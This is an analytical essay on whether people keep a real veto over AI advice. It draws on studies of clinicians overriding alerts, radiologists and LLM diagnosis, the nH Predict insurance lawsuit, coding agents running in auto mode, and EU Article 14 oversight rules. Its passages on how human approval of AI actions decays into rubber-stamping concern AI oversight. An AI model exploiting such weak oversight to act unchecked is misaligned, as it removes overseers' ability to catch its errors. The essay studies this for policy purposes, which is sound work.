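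Clinicians overrode 60% of the painkiller alerts for patients who had taken such drugs before, compared with 4% for patients who had not. One reason for refusing, apparently, was that they took earlier use as a sign that the patient could tolerate the drug. That is reasonable up to a point, but these painkillers can cause bleeding even in people who have used them for years.

### Whether doctors are right to dismiss alerts

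*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined drug-interaction alerts at primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. The practices had already screened out many unimportant alerts, but doctors still overrode 60% of the 24,849 that remained. The researchers checked 496 overrides by the 62 doctors who overrode most often and judged 68% appropriate. Some of the rest put patients at risk of heart damage or sharp falls in blood pressure.

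Doctors did much worse with alerts about drugs and kidney function. According to *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, they overrode 78% of 4,120 such alerts, and only 29% of the 289 overrides examined were appropriate.

The alerts themselves can be very poor. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* reports that 28 of 382 alerts, or 7.3%, were clinically relevant. The researchers chose drugs whose alerts doctors often dismissed, so this sample is worse than a typical one. But doctors did not override 182 of the alerts, so they went along with at least 154 irrelevant ones.

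By the formula for the value of a veto, a doctor who dismissed every alert in that sample unread would do more good than harm if missing a relevant alert were less than 13 times as bad as obeying an irrelevant one. It may well be at least 13 times as bad, since a missed drug interaction can kill. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that false alarms can make doctors override alerts out of habit, including the ones that matter. Doctors who do this use their veto constantly but don't independently review the advice.

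Alerts are therefore a good counterexample to the idea that people stop refusing software, but a weak test of the argument from competition. That argument is about advice that is usually better than a doctor's own judgement. Many alerts come from simple fixed rules and give bad advice, so a clinic that ignores them doesn't fall behind its competitors.

What a doctor has to do to refuse advice also matters, and it differs by tool. An alert blocks the prescription until someone responds, so each refusal leaves a record. A risk score may come with no instruction, so the doctor has nothing definite to refuse. Software that analyzes scans marks a spot that the radiologist can inspect herself. A chatbot gives a diagnosis with reasons, often at the doctor's request, and she can ignore it without telling anyone.

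### What became of APACHE

APACHE (Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation) estimates how likely an intensive-care patient is to die. In 1992, the computer-ethics researchers Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn feared that it would in effect come to dictate doctors' decisions, and Sotala and Yampolskiy cited their warning.

A paper published by the National Academies noted that some doctors hoped to use such scores for individual patients. But Relias Media's *Hippocrates in the ICU* said clinicians rarely calculated an APACHE score before discussing the end of life with a family. Most used no formal risk assessment.

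APACHE proved more useful for judging hospitals. In *Severity of illness*, Lockrem, Lopez and colleagues applied an early version to 613 patients in a surgical intensive-care unit in 1987 and 1988. It predicted that 22.9% would die, and 15.7% did. They recommended reporting predicted deaths alongside actual ones so that units with sicker patients could make fair comparisons.

A score can work well for this purpose and still give a doctor little help with an individual patient. If 100 patients each have an 80% risk of death, a unit that saves 30 of them has probably done well, but a doctor can't use the score to predict which 30 will live. Different scores can also give similar results for a whole unit but considerably different results for the same patient. Doctors therefore had good reason to trust APACHE for groups but not for individuals, although Friedman and Kahn expected trust to grow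 with use.

In InformationWeek's *Can Critical Care Analytics Overcome Ethics Concerns?*, a former employee of the company behind APACHE recalls that it sold both hospitals and those who paid for care predictions of death, length of stay and the resources a patient would need. Predictions of length of stay later caused a dispute at an insurer.

### Radiologists and software that reads scans

Radiologists gave AI too little weight in an experiment by Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023), reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. The radiologists estimated the probability of disease from chest X-rays, seeing some X-rays alone and others with an AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The full dataset covers 227 radiologists and 324 patients. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026) reanalyses the part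 in which 159 radiologists each read 60 cases, 15 under each condition, and never saw the same patient twice.

Clinical history made the radiologists more accurate, but on average the AI's predictions did not. The predictions improved accuracy when they were confident and reduced it when they were uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues attributed this to radiologists giving the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own and ignoring the overlap between the two.

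Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI then gives a result six times as likely in a sick patient as in a healthy one. She should multiply her odds by six, which gives 6 to 4, or 60%. If she gives the AI's result half its proper weight, she multiplies by the square root of six and reaches only 38%. But if she and the AI are both reacting to the same cloudy patch, multiplying by six counts that patch twice. Telling her to trust the AI more would correct the first mistake and make the second worse. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists could overcome these errors, it would usually be better to give each case to either a radiologist or the AI than to both.

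In everyday practice, radiologists seem to grow more willing to agree with AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) examines 117,063 scans from eight sites in one US hospital system. Between 2019 and 2022, the system introduced AI software that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs that kills more than 30% of untreated patients. When the software finds a possible clot, it shows an orange alert and a picture of the suspicious area.

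In the first year, radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged, and by the second year they rejected 12%. When the AI found no clot, they diagnosed one in 2% to 3% of cases throughout. Radiologists and the software disagreed on 3.3% of scans over the whole period with AI, so the overall override rate barely reflects the change.

Radiologists would have agreed with all-clears more often than with flags even if they had trusted both equally. About 10% of these patients have a clot. In pooled studies, software of this type finds 88% of clots and correctly clears 86% of patients without one. At those rates, 59% of its flags would be false alarms, but only 1.5% of its all-clears would be wrong. The hospital's software flagged far fewer scans than those figures imply, so it must have raised fewer false alarms, but its flags would still be wrong more often than its all-clears.

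The fall from 30% to 12% is harder to explain. Radiologists may have learned from later results that the flags were usually right, or they may have stopped checking them properly. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues can't separate these explanations, and they add that hospitals may encourage agreement to avoid missed diagnoses and lawsuits. Radiologists could also have lost some skill, as the doctors in the Polish colonoscopy study may have.

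The number of diagnoses gives a rough check on whether radiologists accepted false flags. The AI flagged about 11% of scans, so accepting an extra 18% of its flags would add about two diagnoses per 100 scans if those flags were all false. Radiologists diagnosed a clot in 10.1% of scans before the software arrived and 10.3% after, and death rates hardly changed. This is only weak evidence against widespread acceptance of false flags, because the mix of patients also changed, with the share of scans from emergency departments rising from 56% to 75%.

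Some radiologists kept refusing the AI's advice. The median radiologist's rejection rate fell from about 20% to zero over five years. At the 95th percentile, the rate fell from about 65% to 30% and then rose back to about 50%. Chance probably exaggerates the extremes, since some radiologists read only a handful of scans, but the hospital system evidently didn't force everyone to agree.

### Diagnostic advice from language models

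Doctors seem more easily misled by an AI that writes out its reasoning. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan from June to August 2025. The 44 doctors had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each worked through six fictitious cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's GPT-4o model. Half could see only correct advice. For the other half, the researchers put serious errors into the advice on three cases.

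NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted the AI. Patel, in a newsletter on medical AI, reports that doctors who could see flawed advice scored an average of 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those with correct advice. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, scores on those cases must have been about 23 percentage points lower.

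The doctors were free to ignore the AI and had no competitors, so rivalry can't explain why its errors misled them. Their training on AI didn't fully protect them. But the trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether doctors did worse with the flawed advice than they would have alone. They still scored fairly well overall, so they must have rejected or corrected some of the errors.

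The radiologists may have resisted advice more because they had the image in front of them and the AI gave them only a probability. A fluent explanation gives a doctor reasons to change her mind, and false reasons can sound as convincing as true ones.

The case for following diagnostic advice has become much stronger. In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), Microsoft AI reported the results of a study in *Science* that compared its system MAI-DxO with generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests:

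| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% correct | 36% correct, with reference materials |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% correct | 47% correct |

This comparison of performance did not measure whether physicians would defer to the system or could catch its mistakes. If they could veto advice that was right 80% of the time, and both kinds of error did equal harm, they would have to refuse wrong advice at more than four times the rate they refused right advice for the veto to prevent more harm than it caused. A doctor who gets fewer than half the cases right alone may still manage that, because spotting a flaw in a diagnosis is often easier than producing the right one. However, the trial in Pakistan is a reason not to assume that doctors will manage it.

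### Liability for following and for refusing

A US patient who sues for malpractice generally has to show that the doctor fell below the *standard of care*, meaning what a reasonably competent doctor would have done, and that this caused harm. AI advice can expose a doctor to liability whether she follows it or rejects it. She usually can't defend following a bad recommendation just by blaming the software, because the decision was hers. If she rejects a good one, the patient's lawyer can show the jury a record of the warning she ignored.

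In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) tested how jurors might react by asking 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor whose choice of treatment had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended standard treatment, people judged the doctor more favourably for following the advice than for rejecting it. Rejecting a recommendation for unusual treatment and giving standard treatment instead brought no similar protection.

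In a similar experiment about radiology, *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues, 2025), more than 1,300 US adults acted as jurors and read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer. In the brain-bleed case, 73% sided with the patient if an AI had flagged the bleed, compared with 50% if the AI had missed it too and 56% if there was no AI. The 73% fell to 49% when jurors also learned how often the AI's flags were false alarms.

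A radiologist who knew these results would have a reason to accept flags she doubted. She would have less reason to accept an all-clear she doubted, because the AI's agreement would protect her only slightly if she missed something. Radiologists in the hospital system shifted in the same direction, becoming more willing to accept flags and no less willing to reject all-clears. But they could also have shifted this way because they learned which flags were right.

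Mock jurors are an imperfect guide to real cases. They read short summaries, hear no expert witnesses and don't deliberate. Most malpractice claims also never reach a jury. Bernstein and colleagues tested only missed diagnoses, but a false positive can do harm too, since a patient with no clot may bleed from the drugs used to treat one.

The standard of care could eventually require doctors to take AI advice, because courts look largely at what other doctors do. Once most radiologists use a tool, one who works without it starts to look careless, and once most accept its flags, a refusal needs a better explanation. Each doctor who defers then makes refusing slightly riskier for the next, even in a town where one hospital has no competitors.

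Courts can also require more than the profession does. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), Washington State's Supreme Court held eye doctors liable for failing to give a cheap glaucoma test to a patient in her early thirties, although the profession did not routinely test people under 40. A court might likewise hold a doctor liable for not using a cheap, accurate AI. Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau (2019), in *When AIs Outperform Doctors*, argued that malpractice law would eventually require machine diagnosis once it was clearly better, and might then discourage doctors from contradicting it.

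But a duty to consult an AI is different from a duty to obey it. A radiologist who looked at the AI's flag, examined the scan again and wrote down why she disagreed could still have met the standard of care. Liability might strengthen independent review if courts gave doctors credit for doing this, but it would weaken review if courts treated every refusal that turned out badly as negligence.

### Insurers' staff and nH Predict

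Some health insurers also use predictive software. In the US, older people can get Medicare, the public health insurance programme, through private *Medicare Advantage* plans. UnitedHealth, the largest of these insurers, uses naviHealth, which a UnitedHealth subsidiary bought in 2020, to manage care after patients leave hospital. naviHealth's software, nH Predict, estimates among other things how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing facility.

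The news site STAT reported that naviHealth staff had to follow the software's estimates almost exactly or risk losing their jobs. According to STAT's account in the Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*, the company set an overall target of keeping stays within 1% of their projected length. For a 17-day stay, 1% is about four hours. An overall target could still allow exceptions, but an employee who let one patient stay five extra days would need to cut almost as many days from other patients' stays.

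Patients and their families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, alleging that it used nH Predict in place of doctors to deny coverage. UnitedHealth rejects this. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) says that about 2,000 care coordinators, who mostly work on patients already in a facility, can approve coverage, but only about 122 doctors can deny it. Coordinators refer cases to these doctors when they are unsure. The company says the doctors apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict, which it calls a tool for planning care.

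Even on this account, the software could affect who loses coverage, because coordinators use it to help decide when they review whether a patient still qualifies. A patient reviewed on day 14 instead of day 21 faces an earlier decision, even if the doctor who makes it never sees the estimate. If STAT is right about the target, a coordinator would also have a strong reason to refer a patient who was staying longer than predicted.

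UnitedHealth's denial rates rose while it was using naviHealth, but they can't settle the dispute. Testimony to the North Dakota Legislature (2025) quotes the US Senate's findings that UnitedHealth denied 8.7% of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2019 and 22.7% in 2022. In July 2026, a letter from two senators on the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) noted that when patients were refused admission to nursing facilities and someone appealed, the company reversed 99.7% of the refusals. That suggests the initial decisions were very poor, at least in the contested cases. But these figures concern requests for admission, and the lawsuit is mainly about ending coverage for patients already admitted. UnitedHealth Group says its doctors never relied on nH Predict to refuse admissions.

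UnitedHealth also denied many requests where it apparently did not use the software. According to the senators' letter, the company refused 66% of requests for admission to inpatient rehabilitation hospitals, compared with an average of 41% at 16 smaller insurers. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) accepted evidence that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for those hospitals.

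The court has not yet ruled on the main allegation. In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law took precedence, but let the patients argue that UnitedHealth broke its promise that clinical staff and doctors would make decisions. The March 2026 order required the company to hand over documents on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the relevant staff. These could show whether coordinators risked their jobs by departing from the estimates.

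In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, UnitedHealth Group again denied the allegations and noted that the court had not certified the case as a class action. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, issued in May, Elkins (2026) gave the patients until 31 December 2026 to seek certification and expected the case to be ready for trial in December 2027. These dates may change, because in September the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) extended one deadline and asked both sides to propose changes to the other deadlines.

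Medicare's rules already forbid what the patients allege. Medicare guidance from February 2024, summarised by the AAMC, an association of US medical schools and teaching hospitals, lets insurers use algorithms to assist with coverage decisions but requires them to consider each patient's medical history, doctor's recommendations and clinical notes. Whiteford, Taylor & Preston's *New CMS Guidance on Use of Algorithms and AI in Prior Authorizations* explains that a doctor or other suitable professional must review any denial on grounds of medical necessity. Software may still predict how long a patient will stay. The guidance therefore protects reviewers' right to disagree with the estimate, but a staff target like the one STAT described could still leave them worse off for disagreeing.

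### Competition, payment, workload or liability

None of these studies compares hospitals that face strong competition with hospitals that face little, so any judgement is indirect. Competition between hospitals probably has little effect on how doctors treat AI advice. Patients can't easily see how often a radiologist rejects an AI's flags, so they are unlikely to choose a hospital on that basis. Competition might have more effect on whether hospitals buy the software.

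Heavy workloads seem to make doctors refuse drug alerts more often. In the kidney study, prescribers who had triggered more than 20 alerts overrode about 90% of them, while the others averaged 70%. Dismissing an alert is the quickest way to finish the prescription. With scans, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues found little sign that heavy workloads make radiologists accept flags without reading them. Radiologists rejected 15.4% of flags at night and 18.5% during the day, a difference that could be due to chance, and those who read the most scans agreed with the AI about as often as those who read the fewest.

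Liability is a more plausible reason for radiologists' growing agreement with AI, since it would change how they treat flags more than how they treat all-clears. Researchers could test this by comparing US states that cap malpractice damages with states that don't. If fear of lawsuits matters, radiologists should reject doubtful flags more readily in states with caps. For drug alerts, the quality of the advice probably matters more than any of these pressures.

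The pressure on insurers' staff most likely comes from how insurers are paid. The government pays Medicare Advantage insurers a largely fixed amount for each member, so they keep much of what they don't spend on care. A monopoly insurer would have the same reason to hold its staff to a short estimate. Competition could add to the pressure, because a plan that spends less on nursing care can offer lower premiums or better benefits. But smaller insurers that approved rehabilitation stays far more often than UnitedHealth were still in business, so competition had not forced them to match its denial rate.

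## Whether advice without autonomy can last

Medicare's rules stop insurers from leaving denials of care entirely to software, but many employers face no such rule. If staff accept nearly all of an AI's recommendations, these employers may see little reason to keep paying people to approve them, and advisory AI could soon give way to autonomous AI.

### The case that it cannot

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern Branwen argues, partly on economic grounds, that advisory systems will lose out to systems that act. People want advice only as a means to a result, just as a driver wants directions in order to arrive. As an AI improves, the person who approves its decisions accounts for more of the remaining time and cost. A firm may then gain by replacing that person with an AI that is worse in some respects but much faster or cheaper.

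Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, shows how much a person can slow things down. Suppose that the person's step takes a share h of the time each decision needs, and that AI makes everything else k times faster. The whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

Even if everything else took no time at all, the process could run only 1/h times as fast as before:

| Person's share of the time | Everything else 10 times faster | Everything else 100 times faster | Limit |
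| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 1% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

If staff account for half the time a task takes, a firm gains almost nothing by making the rest of the work 100 times faster instead of 10. Branwen points out that waiting for staff would be a crippling disadvantage in high-frequency trading.

The law limits how fast a firm can handle each case, but the firm can still handle many cases at once. A bank whose officers spend half an hour on each file can double its output by hiring more officers, so review mainly costs it money. The limit matters most where each step has to wait for the previous one, or where the fastest firm wins the business.

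Whether advice without autonomy can last also depends on what the person has to approve. Suppose an AI agent fixes a program in 100 steps of ten seconds each, and a programmer spends ten seconds approving each step. The job takes 2,000 seconds, half of them hers. If she instead spends two minutes checking the plan and two minutes checking the finished program, the job takes 1,240 seconds and her share of the time falls to 19%. She can no longer veto single steps, but she can still reject the result.

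Branwen also argues that acting makes an AI better at judging. An AI can learn more from less data if it chooses which examples to study, how long to think about a hard case and what experiment to try next. An agent can also behave like a tool by only giving advice, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool, provided it has enough experience to learn when acting doesn't help.

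A credit model learns only from the applicants its bank approved, so it would learn more if it could approve a few doubtful ones as an experiment. But a loan officer could authorize the same experiment, and many of Branwen's examples, such as concentrating on one part of an image, happen entirely inside the program. The argument is a good reason to let an AI direct its own learning, but a much weaker reason to let it lend money without approval.

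#### RAND's two economies

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a RAND report, estimates how much a whole economy might gain from AI autonomy. In the "Tool World" scenario, AI only helps human researchers, making each of them 10% to 90% more productive. In the "Agent World" scenario, AI can fully replace workers and researchers. Each agent produces as much as one to ten human workers, and firms can add more agents by buying computing power. Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations from 2025 to 2045, varying the uncertain quantities.

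On average, Agent World grew by 5.8% a year and Tool World by 2.0%. By 2045 Agent World's economy was 3.55 times as large on average, which the report's introduction describes as nearly four times. A few simulations with explosive growth pull that average up. The median growth rate in Agent World was 4.6%. By my calculation, 20 years of growth at that rate instead of 2.0% makes an economy only about 1.7 times as large.

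Sytsma presents the two worlds as extremes, not forecasts. Agent World assumes that AI is safe and that the economy adapts without disruption. The result depends most on how many agents a given amount of computing power can run. Sytsma had no direct evidence for that number and varied it a thousandfold.

In Tool World, the size of the human workforce limits growth by definition. An economy where agents do most of the work while people approve the plans and results would fit neither scenario, so the estimate probably overstates the cost of keeping a veto. Sytsma also calculates that restricting AI to tools until 2045 would be worthwhile if the other benefits, such as safety, were worth 1.2 to 2.8 times current annual GDP. The model compares whole economies, so it can't show what one firm would gain by dropping the veto before its rivals.

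### The case that it can

Speed matters much less for decisions that people make rarely. If a chief executive spends a month deciding on a factory that takes three years to build, a rival whose AI decides instantly will finish only a month sooner. An autonomous system would have to choose better factories to gain a larger advantage.

In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, Barak and Edelman doubt that a firm run entirely by AI would have much of an advantage over one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers. They expect AI to excel at work that people can judge once it is finished, such as a program or a bridge design. But a long-term strategy depends on the actions of many unpredictable people, and beyond some point even a much more capable mind can't forecast events better than a simple rule of thumb.

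Their AI adviser would also have to explain how a decision would improve something measurable, such as market share. An AI chief executive might pursue a plan that nobody could evaluate until it had run for years, and they think sensible boards would be reluctant to trust it blindly.

Barak and Edelman cite scores from Swedish army entrance tests as evidence that intelligence matters less in leadership. Men who ran companies with at least 250 employees had a lower average score than doctors (6.7 against 7.4) but earned three times as much. In the same data, however, the average rose with company size, from 5.8 for men who ran firms with 10 to 24 employees, so intelligence may matter in leadership after all. Barak and Edelman also wrote when reinforcement learning, which trains an AI by trial and error, had achieved little outside games and other simple settings. Coding agents can now work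 unattended for hours, though this is still far from carrying out a strategy over several years.

If they are right, people could keep control of a company's strategy without losing to autonomous rivals. Their argument gives little reason to expect the same for the smaller decisions that loan officers and radiologists make, since these are mostly the kind of work at which they expect AI to excel.

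Licensing and liability may keep some decisions with people. A regulator can take away a doctor's licence, and a patient can sue her. A rule that a named professional must decide requires a human decision-maker, but the need to compensate victims doesn't in itself, because a company could accept liability for its software instead.

Such a rule may survive competition partly because a signature takes only seconds, so rivalry gives firms little reason to fight it.

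#### Customers who want a banker

Some customers may prefer a service that involves a person. Vanguard sells AI-based investment advice with access to human experts, while its competitor Wealthfront offers a fully automated service. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, tested this preference at one of Germany's largest savings banks in autumn 2021. The bank was considering letting customers invest in personal loans. Yang and colleagues trained an AI to predict from seven facts about each loan whether the borrower would default, and it was right 73% of the time.

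The researchers then asked 27 bankers to assess ten loans each, first alone and again after seeing the AI's estimate of the risk. The bankers had the final say on whether to recommend the investment, and could earn money for accurate recommendations. Their final recommendations differed from the AI's in 30% of cases and were right 3 percentage points less often than the AI's, a difference that could be due to chance.

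Whenever a banker and the AI disagreed, one of them had to be right, so these figures imply that in every 100 recommendations, the bankers corrected about 13 or 14 wrong ones and replaced 16 or 17 correct ones with wrong ones. They disagreed with the AI often, with no clear effect on accuracy. They might have disagreed less if they had seen the AI's actual recommendation, which Yang and colleagues withheld so that the bankers would think critically about its risk estimate.

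In the second part of the experiment, 130 customers received €100 to invest or keep for each of ten loans. They made a decision, saw advice and could then change it. Yang and colleagues told some customers that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from a banker working with an AI. A third group saw the same advice as the second but was told only about the banker.

Yang and colleagues found that people followed advice 15.5 percentage points more often when a banker had worked with the AI than when the AI had worked alone, after adjusting for differences between customers and loans. On the four loans where the advice was identical, customers followed it 79% of the time when a banker was involved and 68% of the time when it came from the AI alone. Customers followed the banker about equally often whether or not they knew about the AI, so they probably didn't think that combining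 the two made the advice more accurate. A follow-up online experiment suggested that people found advice more reassuring when a person was involved.

This gives banks a commercial reason to keep a person in the process, but not necessarily to have that person check anything. The customers couldn't see how carefully the banker had reviewed each loan, so a banker who approved everything would presumably have reassured them just as well. The banker's final say also made customers less likely to use their own right to refuse. That helped them here, because seven of the ten recommendations were correct. Customers paid nothing for the banker's involvement, so the experiment can't show whether they would turn down a cheaper service without a banker. Customers may also have become more comfortable with AI since 2021.

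### Where people still approve each action

By late 2026, practice varied widely between fields:

| Field | Who approves each action | What people still decide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High-frequency trading | Nobody | Strategies, limits and when to stop |
| Programming with AI agents | Often an automated check | The plan and usually the finished change |
| Consumer credit | Often nobody, except near the cut-off | The cut-off and borderline cases |
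| Diagnosis from scans | A radiologist | Each diagnosis |
| Medicare Advantage denials | A doctor or other professional | Each denial on medical grounds |

Programming has changed most recently. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for permission before most actions unless the user changed the settings. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on individual and team plans have run by default since 14 August in "auto mode", where an automated check blocks risky actions and lets the rest go ahead. In October the company announced the same default for most of its Claude apps on those plans. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

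Anthropic justified the change partly by citing users' deference. Users had been approving 97% of requests for permission, though they rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone is weak evidence of deference. The company therefore ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary requests. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while the automated check stopped 89%. Testers caught about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests.

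The testers stopped only six dangerous commands that the automated check would have allowed, so using both would have raised the number stopped from 937 to 943. This is strong evidence that asking a person to approve every command had become nearly useless as a safeguard, though Anthropic sells the product, and people might be more careful with their own projects. The experiment also doesn't show how often the check blocks safe commands.

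Many users had already stopped approving each action. By mid-2026, a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skipped permission requests. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and people who had used it 750 times did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns against 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving actions in advance to supervising by watching and stepping in.

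People also continue to review much of the finished code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of ordinary changes. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for changes with signs of AI use, but this gap disappeared when the analysis gave each contributor equal weight, so a few prolific contributors may explain it. Among "fleet operators", whose work showed the heaviest automation, the rate fell below 30%, though it had been only about 50% for the same group in early 2024, before these tools were in use.

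*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,590 developers at a large software company. Of those who answered the relevant question, 71% said their reviews had shifted towards broader concerns such as design and intent. Using AI to review code was not associated with finding it easier to keep up.

Newman and colleagues also report that organisations differ widely on whether people should review code. Debian, which develops a free operating system, and OWASP, a software-security group, call for human review of every change, while the software company StrongDM instructs its agents that people must not review code at all. Competition has therefore not yet forced everyone who writes software to adopt the same arrangement.

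Agents were still uncommon outside programming in early 2026. Software accounted for nearly half of the actions that agents took through Anthropic's service for developers, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the actions.

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity*, expect agents in existing markets to assist people first and then take over whole tasks. They predict this will happen sooner where people can easily explain what they want. Someone selling a house mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, but a buyer may care about dozens of things, from the commute to the neighbours. Programming is a relatively easy case by this standard, since tests can often show whether a program works. A bad change to a program is also easier to undo than a bad loan.

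### Whether deference leads to autonomy

In programming, people deferred to AI before it was given autonomy, and their deference helped to justify giving it. Once people approve almost everything, an employer can remove them from the process without changing many decisions, and an automated check may well catch more mistakes than they do. Competition probably added to the pressure. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more code changes, and OpenAI's rival coding agent also has an automatic review mode. But customers chose whether to use auto mode, so the extra output may partly reflect other differences between those who did and those who didn't.

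Deference can also delay autonomy by making approval quicker. If the programmer in the earlier example approves each of the 100 steps in one second without reading it, the job takes 1,100 seconds instead of 2,000, and removing her would save only another 100. But if the agent becomes ten times faster, the steps take 100 seconds and her approvals take another 100, so she again accounts for half the time. She also has to stay at her desk, so she can't leave the agent to work overnight.

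When decisions are slow, a firm whose staff almost always follow the AI's advice may have little reason to let the AI act alone. If a loan takes two days to process, removing a five-second approval click saves little time. Where the law requires a named professional, or customers like to see one, a firm can keep a person who rarely refuses and still get nearly all the benefits of an autonomous system. I expect this to be the more common outcome in medicine and insurance for as long as those requirements last.

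Some organisations skip the stage in which people defer to AI advice and let AI decide alone, as high-frequency traders and many consumer lenders did. This autonomy is not always permanent, since the lender in Zhejiang tried it and then went back to loan officers. The officers knew things that were not in the data, which gave the lender a reason to keep them that neither speed nor a signature rule could provide.

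## Rules and designs meant to keep refusal possible

The lender in Zhejiang brought its loan officers back because they made it more money than they cost. Other firms will find that a careful reviewer costs more than she brings in, even if borrowers or patients would benefit from her work. In those firms, a real veto will probably survive only if the law makes it expensive to drop or a better design makes it cheap to keep.

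### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

EU law, as published on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, "remain aware" of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output in any particular case, and stop the system. If a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

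These duties do not apply yet, because the EU has adopted the delay that the Commission proposed in 2025. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, explains that the bodies writing the technical standards had missed two deadlines and by then had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The amending law did not alter the wording of Article 14. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the law's changes mostly cosmetic and said that Brussels had only bought itself time.

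Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, stresses that Article 14 requires a person who is able to override the system, not just someone who is present. The article's provision on automation bias is weaker. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* points out that this provision binds the developer, while the employer controls workload, training and working conditions, which also affect how carefully people check the system's output. A developer might try to comply just by showing users a warning. The paper argues that the law should require measures that work and that employers should share the duty.

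### Green's objection

A rule like this assumes that people can do the job it gives them. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents and concluded that people mostly can't. Of these, 20 restricted decisions made "solely" by machines, 14 stressed human discretion, and 7 asked for "meaningful" human involvement. Green found little evidence that any of these approaches protects people. Staff who only need to be involved can approve the output without reviewing it, and staff with real discretion tend to override good advice and accept bad advice. Explaining how the algorithm works often makes people trust it more, even when it is wrong.

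Green also sees a contradiction when governments adopt algorithms because they predict better than staff, and then ask the same staff to catch the algorithms' mistakes.

The second part of the objection is that a rule that keeps a person in the loop can protect the people who chose a bad system, by giving them someone junior to blame. After police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a false facial-recognition match, the companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the investigators, although the chief himself had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

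A later experiment supports Green. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues found that 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany were as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as a fair one. The European Commission (2025) concluded from this study that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination.

But the contradiction is less severe than it looks. The loan officer doesn't need to predict defaults better than the model across all files, only to recognise the few where she knows something it doesn't, as the sellers in the trade-credit experiment apparently did. Green's own survey cites a study in which child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania caught many of an algorithm's errors. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* offers a sensible compromise: the law should require companies to test oversight, since it works in some jobs and fails in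 others.

### How large a fine would have to be

Competing firms will keep to a duty of oversight only if breaking it costs them more than it saves. In the trap version of the game between two banks, a bank that stops reviewing gains 3 if its rival still reviews and 2 if its rival has stopped too. An expected fine above 3 therefore makes reviewing the better choice whatever the rival does. If inspectors catch one offender in ten, the fine itself must exceed 30, which is three times what each bank earns when both review.

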